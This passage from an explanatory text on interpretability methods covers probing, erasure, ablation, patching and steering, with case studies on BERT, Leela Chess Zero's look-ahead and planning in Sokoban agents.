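|---|---|
| Probe recovers less than half of the possible improvement over guessing | 106 |
| Probe recovers the state, but the agent scores below 85% of the best possible | 21 |
| Probe recovers the state, and the agent scores at least 85% | 26 |

The agent still reached 85% in only two of the 106 tasks in the first row, so a good score in these tasks usually meant that the agent had the state. Having the state was a much less reliable sign of a good score, as the 21 tasks in the second row show. These proportions depend on the mix of tasks, and Allchin chose to include many hard ones.

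Where the researcher probes a network can also change the conclusion about whether it represents a hidden object. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, studied V-JEPA 2, a network that learns from video without reward. Its encoder turns the visible video into activations, and its predictor fills in hidden regions. After a box closed over a ball, a probe could detect from the encoder's activations that the ball was inside for the remaining 3.5 seconds. The same probe found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes after half a second, and in none after that.

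### Erasing the information

A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it, a distinction that *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also draws. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), probes found information about the opponent's future moves, but interventions gave no conclusive evidence that the network used it.

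Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turn the probe itself into an intervention. If the network uses a fact, erasing it should make the network worse at its task. They train a linear probe, remove the direction it reads, train a new probe on what is left, and continue until no linear probe beats guessing the most common answer. To remove a direction w of length 1 from activations z, they compute

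z′ = z − (w · z) w

With z = (5, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), w · z is 3 and z′ is (3.2, −2.4). Then w · z′ is 0, so the probe's output no longer distinguishes this case from any other.

They applied this to BERT, a language model, and measured how often it still predicted the right word after erasure. Before erasure, it did so about 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

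| Erased fact | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could detect the start of a phrase quite well from BERT's activations, but erasing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Part-of-speech information clearly mattered, because erasing it did far more damage than removing dimensions at random. Elazar and colleagues say the same of grammatical relations, but that evidence is much weaker, because erasing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations at each word. That leaves very little, and removing 738 dimensions at random did almost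 as much damage.

Erasure has other limits. It also removes anything correlated with the fact, so in a game where the opponent's paddle always follows the ball, erasing the ball's height would erase the paddle's height too. It removes only what a linear probe can find. If erasing a fact doesn't hurt performance, that shows only that the network doesn't need the fact at that point, since it may have used it in an earlier layer. In an agent, the next frame may restore the erased information, so the experimenter has to erase it at every step.

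*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports a related test on agents with recurrent memory. Agents normally took around 250 steps to settle into a solution, but only about 50 when given a memory state saved from an agent that had already settled. When the experimenters first randomised the dimensions of that state most closely related to behaviour, agents again took about 250 steps. This is good evidence that the solution depends on those dimensions, but it doesn't show what information they hold. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Jin and Jia, 2025) likewise reports that disturbing the most informative dimensions makes a maze agent navigate much worse.

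An experimenter can also replace an encoded fact with a false one, rather than erase it, and check whether the agent makes the error the false fact should cause. Allchin did this in five agents trained on the same task, all of which played poorly although probes could read the state. Changing the encoded state produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 4% to 7% for random changes of the same size. Three of the agents seem to have used the state at least sometimes. In the other two, changing the state produced the predicted action no more often than random changes did.

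### What a failed probe shows

A network can use information that a linear probe fails to find, because its later layers aren't limited to what a linear probe can do. Elazar and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that if a probe does no better than chance, the network can't be using the information. In one late layer of DIAMOND, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout scored −0.27, while a probe with hidden layers scored 0.91. The larger probe may have done some of the computation itself, but it couldn't have found the ball if the information had been absent from the layer.

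A probe can also fail because of its own restrictions. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network that marks a threatened queen by activating a unit at the queen's square. A probe limited to a few units will detect threats only on the squares where queens are most often in danger. Other failures come from probing the wrong layer, having too few examples of a rare event, or reading a single frame when the network stores the information across several.

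A negative result is more convincing when the researcher has shown that the probe would have found the information if the network had it. Allchin first confirmed that the same type of network could represent the hidden state, then tried a non-linear probe on the 106 cases where a linear probe had failed. It failed in 103 of them. Probing the agents on random play instead of their own games left 102 failures. These checks make it likely that most of the agents had not learned the state in any readily usable form, which a single failed linear probe could not have established.

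## Ablation, patching and steering, with chess as the example

To find out whether an agent uses a fact that a probe has found in its activations, researchers have to change the network. Ablation removes or neutralises part of the network, activation patching replaces activations with those from another run, and steering adds a chosen direction to them. Blocking attention links in the robot model π0.5 and erasing part-of-speech information from BERT are both examples of ablation.

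Some of the most detailed experiments of this kind concern Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network alone, with the search switched off. This network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. A slightly smaller version has reached ratings above 2,600 on the website Lichess without search, far above most amateurs.

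The policy network learns from search rather than directly from wins. Leela plays against itself, searching from each position, and training moves the network's probability for each move towards that move's share of the search's visits. The version in these experiments learned from searches by an earlier network. Looking ahead internally could help the network match the search results, but so could storing many rules about which moves usually turn out well.

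### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

A part of a network is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it. It is sufficient if the behaviour still occurs when only that part works normally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* turns these definitions into scores:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the part ablated) / (normal performance)

sufficiency = (performance with everything else ablated) / (normal performance)

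Suppose a network solves 80% of a set of puzzles. It solves 20% with one group of attention heads ablated, and 32% with everything except that group ablated. The group's necessity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75 and its sufficiency is 32/80 = 0.40. Removing these heads eliminates most of the network's success, but keeping only them preserves less than half of it. According to the survey, researchers rarely find a small set of parts that is both necessary and sufficient, and the sets they find typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

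A part can have a low necessity score even if the model uses it. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough, ablating one changes nothing, so each has a necessity of zero.

Patching can test whether information is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. Putting activations from a changed position into a normal run tests whether the network needs the original information at that point in the network. Putting the original activations into the run on the changed position tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. Steering shows that shifting activations in some direction is enough to change what the network does, but not whether the network relies on that direction in a normal run.

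### What to put in place of an activation

Every ablation has to replace the value it removes with another. For example, an invented unit has an activation of 6 when White's king is in danger and 4 when it is safe, and each case makes up half of all positions. The next unit subtracts 3 from this activation and sets any negative result to zero. The table shows a position in which the king is in danger.

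| Replacement | Activation | Next unit's output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean over all positions | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Value from a run with a safe king | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Danger to the king changes the input to the next unit by 2, and only substituting the value from another run measures this correctly. Substituting zero overstates the effect because it also removes the 4 that is present in every position. Substituting the mean, 5, keeps that 4 but understates the effect because the mean is halfway between the values for danger and safety. Neither zero nor 5 ever occurs in play, so later layers may respond to them abnormally.

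A value from another run is realistic by itself, though it may fit badly with the rest of the network's activations. The result also depends on which run the researcher chooses. If the king is in danger in both positions, the patch changes nothing, even if the unit is important.

Setting an attention weight to zero is less drastic than setting an activation to zero, because most weights in a typical attention pattern are already close to zero.

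### A patch measured in log-odds

The chess experiments measure effects in log-odds. If the network gives the right move a probability p, its log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

A fall of 1.88 in log-odds takes a probability of 50% down to 13%, but takes 99% down only to 94%. The same change in log-odds would therefore look much smaller if measured in probabilities when the starting probability was close to 100%.

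In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black's pawn takes the knight, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can patch the activations for h4 alone. The probabilities below are invented.

| Run | Probability of knight to g6 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
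| Original position | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Changed position, where the knight move no longer wins | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| Original, with h4 patched from the changed position | 0.35 | −0.62 |
| Changed, with h4 patched from the original position | 0.15 | −1.73 |

Patching h4 in the original run lowers the log-odds by 2.01, which is 46% of the 4.33 between the two positions. For the opposite patch, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a standard measure of recovery:

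recovery = (patched − changed) / (original − changed)

Here that is (−1.73 + 2.94) / 4.33, or 28%. In this example the network depends heavily on information at h4, but patching in only that information from the original run restores little of the preference for the knight move.

### Evidence that the network looks ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves but a much smaller network doesn't, because the smaller network's failure suggests that simple rules aren't enough to solve them. They count each player's turn as one move, so in the example the knight goes to g6 on the first move and the rook goes to h4 on the third.

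Each puzzle also needed a changed position for patching. A program tried a few hundred small changes per puzzle: adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. It then

- kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10%,
- rejected those that lowered the small network's log-odds for that move by more than 0.2,
- rejected those that made the position much better for the player, since some other move might simply have become very strong, and
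- chose the remaining change that affected the small network's move probabilities least.

This selects differences that affect Leela but hardly affect the small network. Such differences are more likely to involve look-ahead, though they could also involve a sophisticated rule that the small network never learned.

The researchers then patched one square in one layer at a time. Unsurprisingly, the square where the position had changed mattered most in early layers, and the square where the first move ends mattered most in late layers. In the layers between, however, the network depended on the square where the third move ends. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average. Among the 61 squares other than these three, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

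The attention heads provide evidence that the network represents a future rook move, rather than treating h4 as important simply because it is a weak spot near the black king. When the researchers patched the heads one at a time, head L12H12, in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight ran from the square of the first move to the square of the third, so information passed from the third square to the first. Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 18%. This had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In most puzzles, though, it lowered the log-odds by less than 1.5, so this link is only part of the explanation.

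Other heads attend along the lines on which a particular piece can move. Out of 360 heads, the researchers found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the rook example, they would stop the rook heads from moving information out of h4, except to the square the rook comes from. The network can then still represent the move to h4, but has more difficulty computing what a rook there would do. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, cuts like this lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Cutting the heads for other pieces, or cutting links from a random square, had little effect. This is the strongest evidence for look-ahead in the study, because the damage depends on which piece will be on the square two moves later.

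A probe predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights. The researchers kept only puzzles with one clearly best line, which makes such accuracy possible.

The results depend on the type of puzzle. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent immediately captures on the square where the first move ended, as in the example, compared with 47% before selection. In the other 17%, most effects were weaker, and the result for L12H12 was reversed, with the 4,095 other weights mattering more than the single link. Asiaee argues that an intervention score is always an average over some range of inputs and interventions, and that researchers should state this range and a margin of error. By a standard formula, estimating a score between 0 and 1 to within ±0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 tests, if the number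 is fixed in advance. With 22,500 puzzles, the margin of error is very small, and the mix of puzzles is the bigger concern.

### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes predicted more distant moves less accurately. For the seventh move, their accuracy was low but still better than on a random network. Patching the square of the fifth move affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied widely.

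Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves end on the same square. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved elsewhere. The head responded to this pattern whether it occurred on moves one to three or later in the line, which suggests a general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each distance. It also mattered more in puzzles ending in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in the other puzzles. When all three moves ended on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

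Jenner and colleagues had followed only the best line, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, each with its own continuation. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network weighs the two continuations against each other, but two learned patterns that each add support to one move would produce the same result, because raising one move's probability lowers the other's. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

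### Right moves that disappear before the output

These studies mostly examined puzzles that the network solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) examined puzzles it gets wrong, using a method called the logit lens. This method sends a middle layer's activations straight to the network's output stage to show what the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. In Leela, this means setting the contributions of all later layers to zero while keeping the steps that rescale the activations.

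The moves obtained in this way make sense as chess. When the layers played one another, the estimated rating rose from 351 for the raw input to 1,055 at layer 9, 1,670 at the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network. But the top move can change several times from layer to layer. In one puzzle, the winning knight move ranked first at layer 6, a queen check that loses the queen ranked first at layers 9 and 10, and a rook move ranked first at layer 12. The full network gave the knight move a probability of about 88%.

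In other puzzles, the right move ranks first in a middle layer but not at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. The right move involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead.

The logit lens alone can't show that a middle layer has solved a puzzle. It only decodes activations, and it does so by passing them to an output stage that never receives them in normal play. A crude preference for checks and captures could also rank the right move first by luck, since 76.9% of the forgotten solutions are checks and 77.9% are captures.

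Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the single link in L12H12 lowered the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. So look-ahead was still raising the probability of the right move, even though the network played another.

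The researchers also tested whether the middle-layer solutions depended on look-ahead. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move ranked first at the second-to-last layer. They then cut links and checked whether the move still ranked first at that layer.

| Links cut | Right move no longer on top |
|---|---|
| Look-ahead link in L12H12 | 29.9% |
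| Strongest other link in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| All 4,095 other links in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Look-ahead links in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| Strongest other link in each of these two heads | 7.5% |

So look-ahead was necessary for a substantial share of these solutions. For the rest, the information may have travelled by other routes, or a simpler preference may have been enough.

The network's value output, which estimates the chance of winning, averages only 21.6% before the move in forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. After the right move, the average for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. Some layers favour the winning move, but the value output is low until that move is played, so the claim that the network "has solved the puzzle internally" is too strong.

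### Steering away from safe play

Sandmann and colleagues investigated what displaces the right move by using Stockfish 8, an older chess program, to score every legal move for qualities such as king safety and threats. They then weighted these scores by the probability each layer gave to each move. Early and middle layers gave higher probabilities to attacking moves, while late layers shifted towards moves that protected the player's own king or reduced the opponent's threats.

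They then steered the network against this late preference. For a quality such as reducing threats, they calculated the direction in activation space that most increases the network's preference for it, averaged over ordinary positions. With v for that direction, scaled to length 1, and n for the average size of the layer's activations, the new activations are

h′ = h + α n v

A negative α pushes against the preference. The best setting they found was α = −0.5 at the second-to-last layer, applied to the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, the network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In tests on the general puzzles, random directions had much less effect.

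This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that steering lets the look-ahead result influence the final move. Puzzle solutions tend to be bold moves, so a push towards attack should help even without look-ahead. In the general set, the steered network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. An experimenter could test this by steering the network while cutting the look-ahead links in L12H12 and L13H3. If the network still solved about 70% of the forgotten puzzles, steering would be working mainly by favouring attacking moves.

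### From having an algorithm to acting on it

Even if a network represents a winning line, and this representation raises the probability of the line's first move, the agent may not play the move found by look-ahead. In many of the forgotten puzzles, both conditions hold but the agent plays a different move, because later layers give that move more support.

Jenner and colleagues had good reason to study only solved puzzles, since otherwise it would be hard to know which line to look for. But that choice meant they couldn't measure how often look-ahead decides the move. The forgotten puzzles make up 27% of the forgotten and solved puzzles combined. Both sets contain only difficult puzzles, so this is not an estimate for ordinary chess, but it is too large to dismiss as a rare exception.

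Before claiming that an agent acts on an algorithm, a researcher should test cases where the algorithm's result conflicts with the agent's other preferences, and report how often the agent's action follows the algorithm. In chess, these cases would include positions where the winning move looks dangerous. A wrong move also doesn't prove that the agent failed to compute the right one.

Sandmann and colleagues checked whether incorrect training targets could explain the network's failure to choose these moves. They ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the right move, so the training target would have been correct. They suggest that the network learned a preference for safety that works in most positions and carries over to rare ones where it doesn't.

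The complete program can also recover the right move if it searches for long enough. Leela's program may therefore act on its look-ahead in a position where its policy network does not. Removing the last layer would not solve the problem, because the full network is much stronger in ordinary games.

### Ways an intervention can mislead

Any intervention can put the network in a state that normal play never produces. Leela's original network also receives the seven previous positions, but a changed position has no real history. Jenner and colleagues avoided this problem by training their copy of the network further, until it no longer depended on the history. Sandmann and colleagues used the original network and kept the real history, so no legal move led from the last recorded position to the changed one. They then repeated the patching with the current position in every history slot, and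 again with the retrained network, and found the same overall pattern. The steering experiment raises a similar concern, because it added a change half as large as the layer's average activations.

Another part of the network may also compensate for the one that the researcher removes. In the forgotten puzzles, cutting the look-ahead links in both L12H12 and L13H3 made the right move lose its lead much more often than cutting them in L12H12 alone. A researcher who had tested only L12H12 would have underestimated how much the network depended on look-ahead. A small effect from one ablation is therefore weak evidence that the information doesn't matter, and researchers should also ablate likely backups together.

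Patching only one direction within a layer can produce a more misleading result. Suppose a layer has two numbers, (a, b). a is 1 when h4 is defended and −1 when it isn't, but nothing later in the network depends on it. b is dormant: it is always 0 in normal play, although a nonzero value would change the output by 2b. So the network doesn't use this layer's information about h4.

A researcher now patches along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71), perhaps because a search for directions with large effects selected it. The activations are (1, 0) in the original run and (−1, 0) in the other. Their components along v are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch subtracts 1.41 times v:

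(1, 0) − 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, −1)

The second number is now −1 and the output falls by 2, even though that number was 0 in both runs. The patch has activated a dormant part of the layer, which can be mistaken for evidence that the network uses the direction to represent whether h4 is defended. Patching the whole layer changes (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, which exposes the error. The main chess patches replaced all of a square's activations in a layer, so this problem doesn't affect them. It can affect patches along a probe's direction, and steering can also activate dormant directions.

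Finally, a large enough disturbance will change almost any network's output. In the forgotten puzzles, the right move was often only narrowly ahead at the second-to-last layer, with a median probability of 0.39, so even the control of cutting an unrelated strong link displaced it in 5.8% of cases. The difference between 29.9% and 5.8% is therefore better evidence than the 29.9% alone. Steering improved play, which is harder to attribute to general damage, but this result still needs a comparison with random pushes of the same size.

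### Frequent use and importance

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, reports a case in which studying the most frequently active parts of a network would have misled researchers. The agent played Go on a 7 × 7 board. Pravetz grouped its internal states into 64 clusters, called concepts, and trained a new policy that received only the number of the current concept. This policy won all its games against GnuGo, a standard Go program. Pravetz then ablated one concept at a time by making the agent play a random legal move whenever that concept was active.

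| Concept | Fall in win rate after ablation (points) | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| C47 | 9.4 | 33.0% |
| C16 | 48.2 | 15.4% |
| C29 | 9.4 | 6.3% |
| C6 | 7.2 | 4.6% |

Ablating C47, the most common concept, lowered the agent's win rate by 9.4 points. Ablating C16 lowered it by 48.2 points, although C16 was active less than half as often. Relative to the share of positions where each concept was active, the drop was about eleven times as large for C16. Each of the 60 other concepts that Pravetz tested lowered the win rate by less than 5 points when ablated.

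However, this ablation replaces moves rather than removing information from a normal network. C16 may simply cover positions where a random move usually loses, while C47 may cover positions where most moves are good enough. The experiment also doesn't show what either concept represents. The clusters changed considerably when Pravetz repeated the grouping from different random starting points, so another run might not produce a concept like C16. GnuGo was also a weak opponent on this small board, since a policy that ignored the position and always gave the same output beat it in 97.2% of games.

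## Sokoban as a full case of evidence for planning

Leela's chess network learned by imitating a search, so it could copy the results of look-ahead. Agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban have learned from reward alone, without a search or a built-in model of the game. Researchers have studied one design of Sokoban agent with behavioural tests, probes, steering and ablation, and have traced part of its play to individual weights. That design is therefore a good case for judging how much these methods can establish together.

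### An agent that plays better after a pause

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) tests whether an ordinary network can learn to plan. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, earns 10 for finishing the level and loses a small amount for every step. There are three sets of levels: random "unfiltered" levels, medium levels that a weaker trained agent failed ten times, and hard levels that a stronger agent failed ten times.

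The network is called a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them from the current picture, the layer below, and its own previous numbers for that square and the eight around it. The usual version has three layers and runs all three of them three times before each move, which makes nine rounds of computation. Each run through the layers is called a tick. The network also feeds a summary of the whole board back into every square. A final set of layers turns the grid into move probabilities and a value estimate.

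After a billion training steps, the DRC agent solved 99% of unseen unfiltered levels. A plain convolutional network solved 92%, and I2A, an agent that simulates future steps with a learned model, solved 84%. When the levels had seven boxes instead of four, the DRC agent's success fell by only 3.5%. On Box-World, the puzzle with coloured keys, the same design solved about 80% of levels after 200 million steps, while the relational agent that Zambaldi and colleagues had designed for the puzzle solved fewer than 10% at that point.

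The most suggestive result came when Guez and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more computation but no new information. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, while a simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory didn't improve. They chose to define planning by behaviour, looking for an agent that copes with new layouts, learns from little data and benefits from extra time to compute. Their agent did all three.

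However, a network whose memory takes a few steps to settle would also benefit from waiting. The agent is probably not waiting for information from distant squares, since nine rounds are enough for that information to cross an 8 × 8 board within a single move. But the behaviour doesn't show what the network computes while the agent waits.

### Walking in circles

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and looked at where the extra time helped. Six steps of waiting raised its success rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard levels. In the levels it solved only after waiting, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

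The researchers also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. If it does this to gain time to plan, making it wait should make the circles unnecessary. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps eliminated about 75% of the circles it would have made in the first five steps. In another test, they replaced each circle with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps.

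The original agent has no action for standing still, so the researchers also trained versions that can wait, with a lower penalty for waiting than for moving. As the waiting penalty fell, these agents waited more and circled less, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same. This is good evidence that training favoured a way of gaining extra computation, though a few of the circles may still be accidental.

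### Reading a plan from each square

To find out what the agent computes, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two facts about each square of the board:

- whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive, and
- whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction the next box will go.

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers can label a square only after the level ends, because the correct label depends on what the agent does later. If the agent pushes a box right from a square on move 12, and no box leaves that square again, the square's label is "right" up to move 12 and "never" afterwards.

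The table gives macro F1 scores, calculated from the class scores the researchers report. The probes on the raw board take the symbol for each square (wall, box, target and so on) as input instead of the agent's activations.

| What the probe reads | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
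| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The gap is large, but the raw-board probe is at a disadvantage because its input is only one square or a small patch, whereas the agent's activations for a square can contain information from the whole board. The small difference between one square and nine in layer 2 is more informative, because it shows that the network stores most of its information about a square's future at that square.

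When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In 1,000 levels, the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and found that the predictions became steadily more accurate from tick to tick. So the agent's memory comes to contain more of its eventual route while it stands still. This fits the benefit of waiting much better than a general settling of the memory would.

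### Steering the agent onto a longer route

If the arrows guide the agent, changing them should change its route. To test this, Bush and colleagues built 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 25 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. They reflected and rotated these to make 200 levels of each type. When the arrows are left unchanged, the agent takes the short route.

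To change an arrow, the researchers added the probe's weights for the desired answer to the square's activations. They marked the squares of the short route "never" at every step, and marked the start of the long route with the appropriate direction until the agent or the box had set off along it. The steering counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. The table shows the percentage of successes, with the standard deviation over five sets of vectors.

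| Layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 (±0.5) | 33.7 (±32.7) | 56.2 (±1.4) | 31.5 (±13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1 (±1.9) | 29.8 (±36.8) | 72.7 (±1.1) | 30.9 (±25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8 (±0.0) | 27.8 (±37.9) | 80.6 (±2.4) | 4.1 (±5.4) |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's route, but their results varied widely. They worked in 27.8% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one of the five sets worked in more than 60% of levels. These levels offer just two routes, so almost anything that disturbs the short one may send the agent along the other. The strongest comparison is therefore the box's route in layer 3, where the probe's vectors worked in 80.6% of levels and random ones in 4.1%. In layer 1, the difference for the box's route is only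 about 25 points.

When the researchers left out the "never" marks, steering became less successful, especially for the agent's route. Much of the effect on that route therefore came from closing the short path rather than suggesting the long one.

In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on ordinary hard levels instead of specially built ones. They edited the square where a box or the agent stood and checked whether the box or agent then moved in the new direction.

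| Edited fact | Average over new directions | At least one new direction works |
|---|---|---|
| Box's direction | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent's direction | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The second column is fairer for boxes, because the edits seemed to fail when the new direction would have left the box stuck. The agent's own direction was much harder to change here than in the specially built levels. The agent's main plan seems to be about the boxes, and its own moves largely follow from that plan.

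### Plans in single channels

Each layer of the network stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers across all squares, so the three layers have 96 channels in total. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all of them and found that many can be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong activation at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. The network also has separate channels for roughly the next ten steps and for later ones, so it can store two different pushes for the same square when two boxes have to pass through it at different times.

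The researchers then edited channels in 10,000 positions. They counted an edit as successful if it made the agent switch to an action that the channel's label predicted.

| Type of channel | Number | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of future box pushes | 20 | 86.3% |
| Direction of future agent moves | 10 | 53.2% |
| Several directions combined | 29 | not given |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
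| Next action, across the whole board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 | not given |
| No label | 21 | not given |

The scores for future moves are better evidence of planning than the highest scores, which come from channels that contain only the next action and are therefore almost part of the output. Editing the agent channels worked far more often than editing along the earlier probe's direction, which had succeeded in 20.7% of cases. For boxes, the improvement from 82.5% to 86.3% is within the margin of error.

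The first three types make up the 59 "path channels". To test whether the agent needs them, the researchers erased what a channel had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current picture and the other channels.

| Erased channels | Fall in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

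The last row is an important control. It erases as many channels as the second row, so the number of channels can't explain the difference between them. But the test removes only stored information, so it hardly affects channels that the network recomputes at every step. The other channels, which include the ones that pass on the next action, may therefore still be important despite the 10.5% result.

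### How the weights build a route

Because the plan is in identifiable channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could look at the weights between them and work out how a route develops.

1. When a level begins, weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent activate the path channels at nearby squares.
2. Other weights copy an activation to the next square in the same direction. Some extend a route forward from a box, and others extend it backward from a target. Weaker weights start a turn, so a route usually continues straight until something blocks it.
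3. Walls, targets and boxes add negative values, which stop the route from running through them.
4. If a route reaches a dead end, the negative value spreads back along it and erases it.
5. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a dead end changes the plan. A box can go right or down, and a wall is two squares to its right. At the box's square, "right" starts at 0.6 and "down" stays at 0.4. The wall has a fixed value of −2 in the "right" channel. At each tick, each square on the route before the wall adds half the next square's value to its own.

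| Tick | "Right" at the box's square | "Right" at the next square | "Down" at the box's square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −2.6 | 0.4 |

The plan stays "push right" for two ticks and then changes to "down". In this example, an agent that has to move at tick 2 pushes the box the wrong way, while one that waits another tick chooses correctly.

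The researchers tested this account by turning the negative values at walls positive. In one level, the network then planned a route straight through the wall, as the account predicts. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had collapsed next to a negative square. Editing the long-term channels prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases, but editing the short-term channels prevented it in only 48.9%. Negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as settling the competition between directions.

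### A 40 × 40 level and four more networks

The account also explains why the DRC fails on some large boards. Its final layers accept only boards of the size used in training, but the earlier layers can process any size, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final layers with a small probe that reads the next move. The network then solved 64 of 484 levels larger than its training levels in both dimensions. But it failed simple zigzag corridors on boards of 16 × 16 or more, however long it waited.

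The network can fail on large boards because activations in its path channels weaken as a route gets longer and fade before the two ends meet. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update the memory by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 × 25 and a winding level of 40 × 40. (The main text of the 2025 paper gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.2 solves the large level and 1.4 leaves the plan stuck in a loop.) This repair follows from the explanation, so its success is strong evidence for it, although the researchers tried it on only a few types of level.

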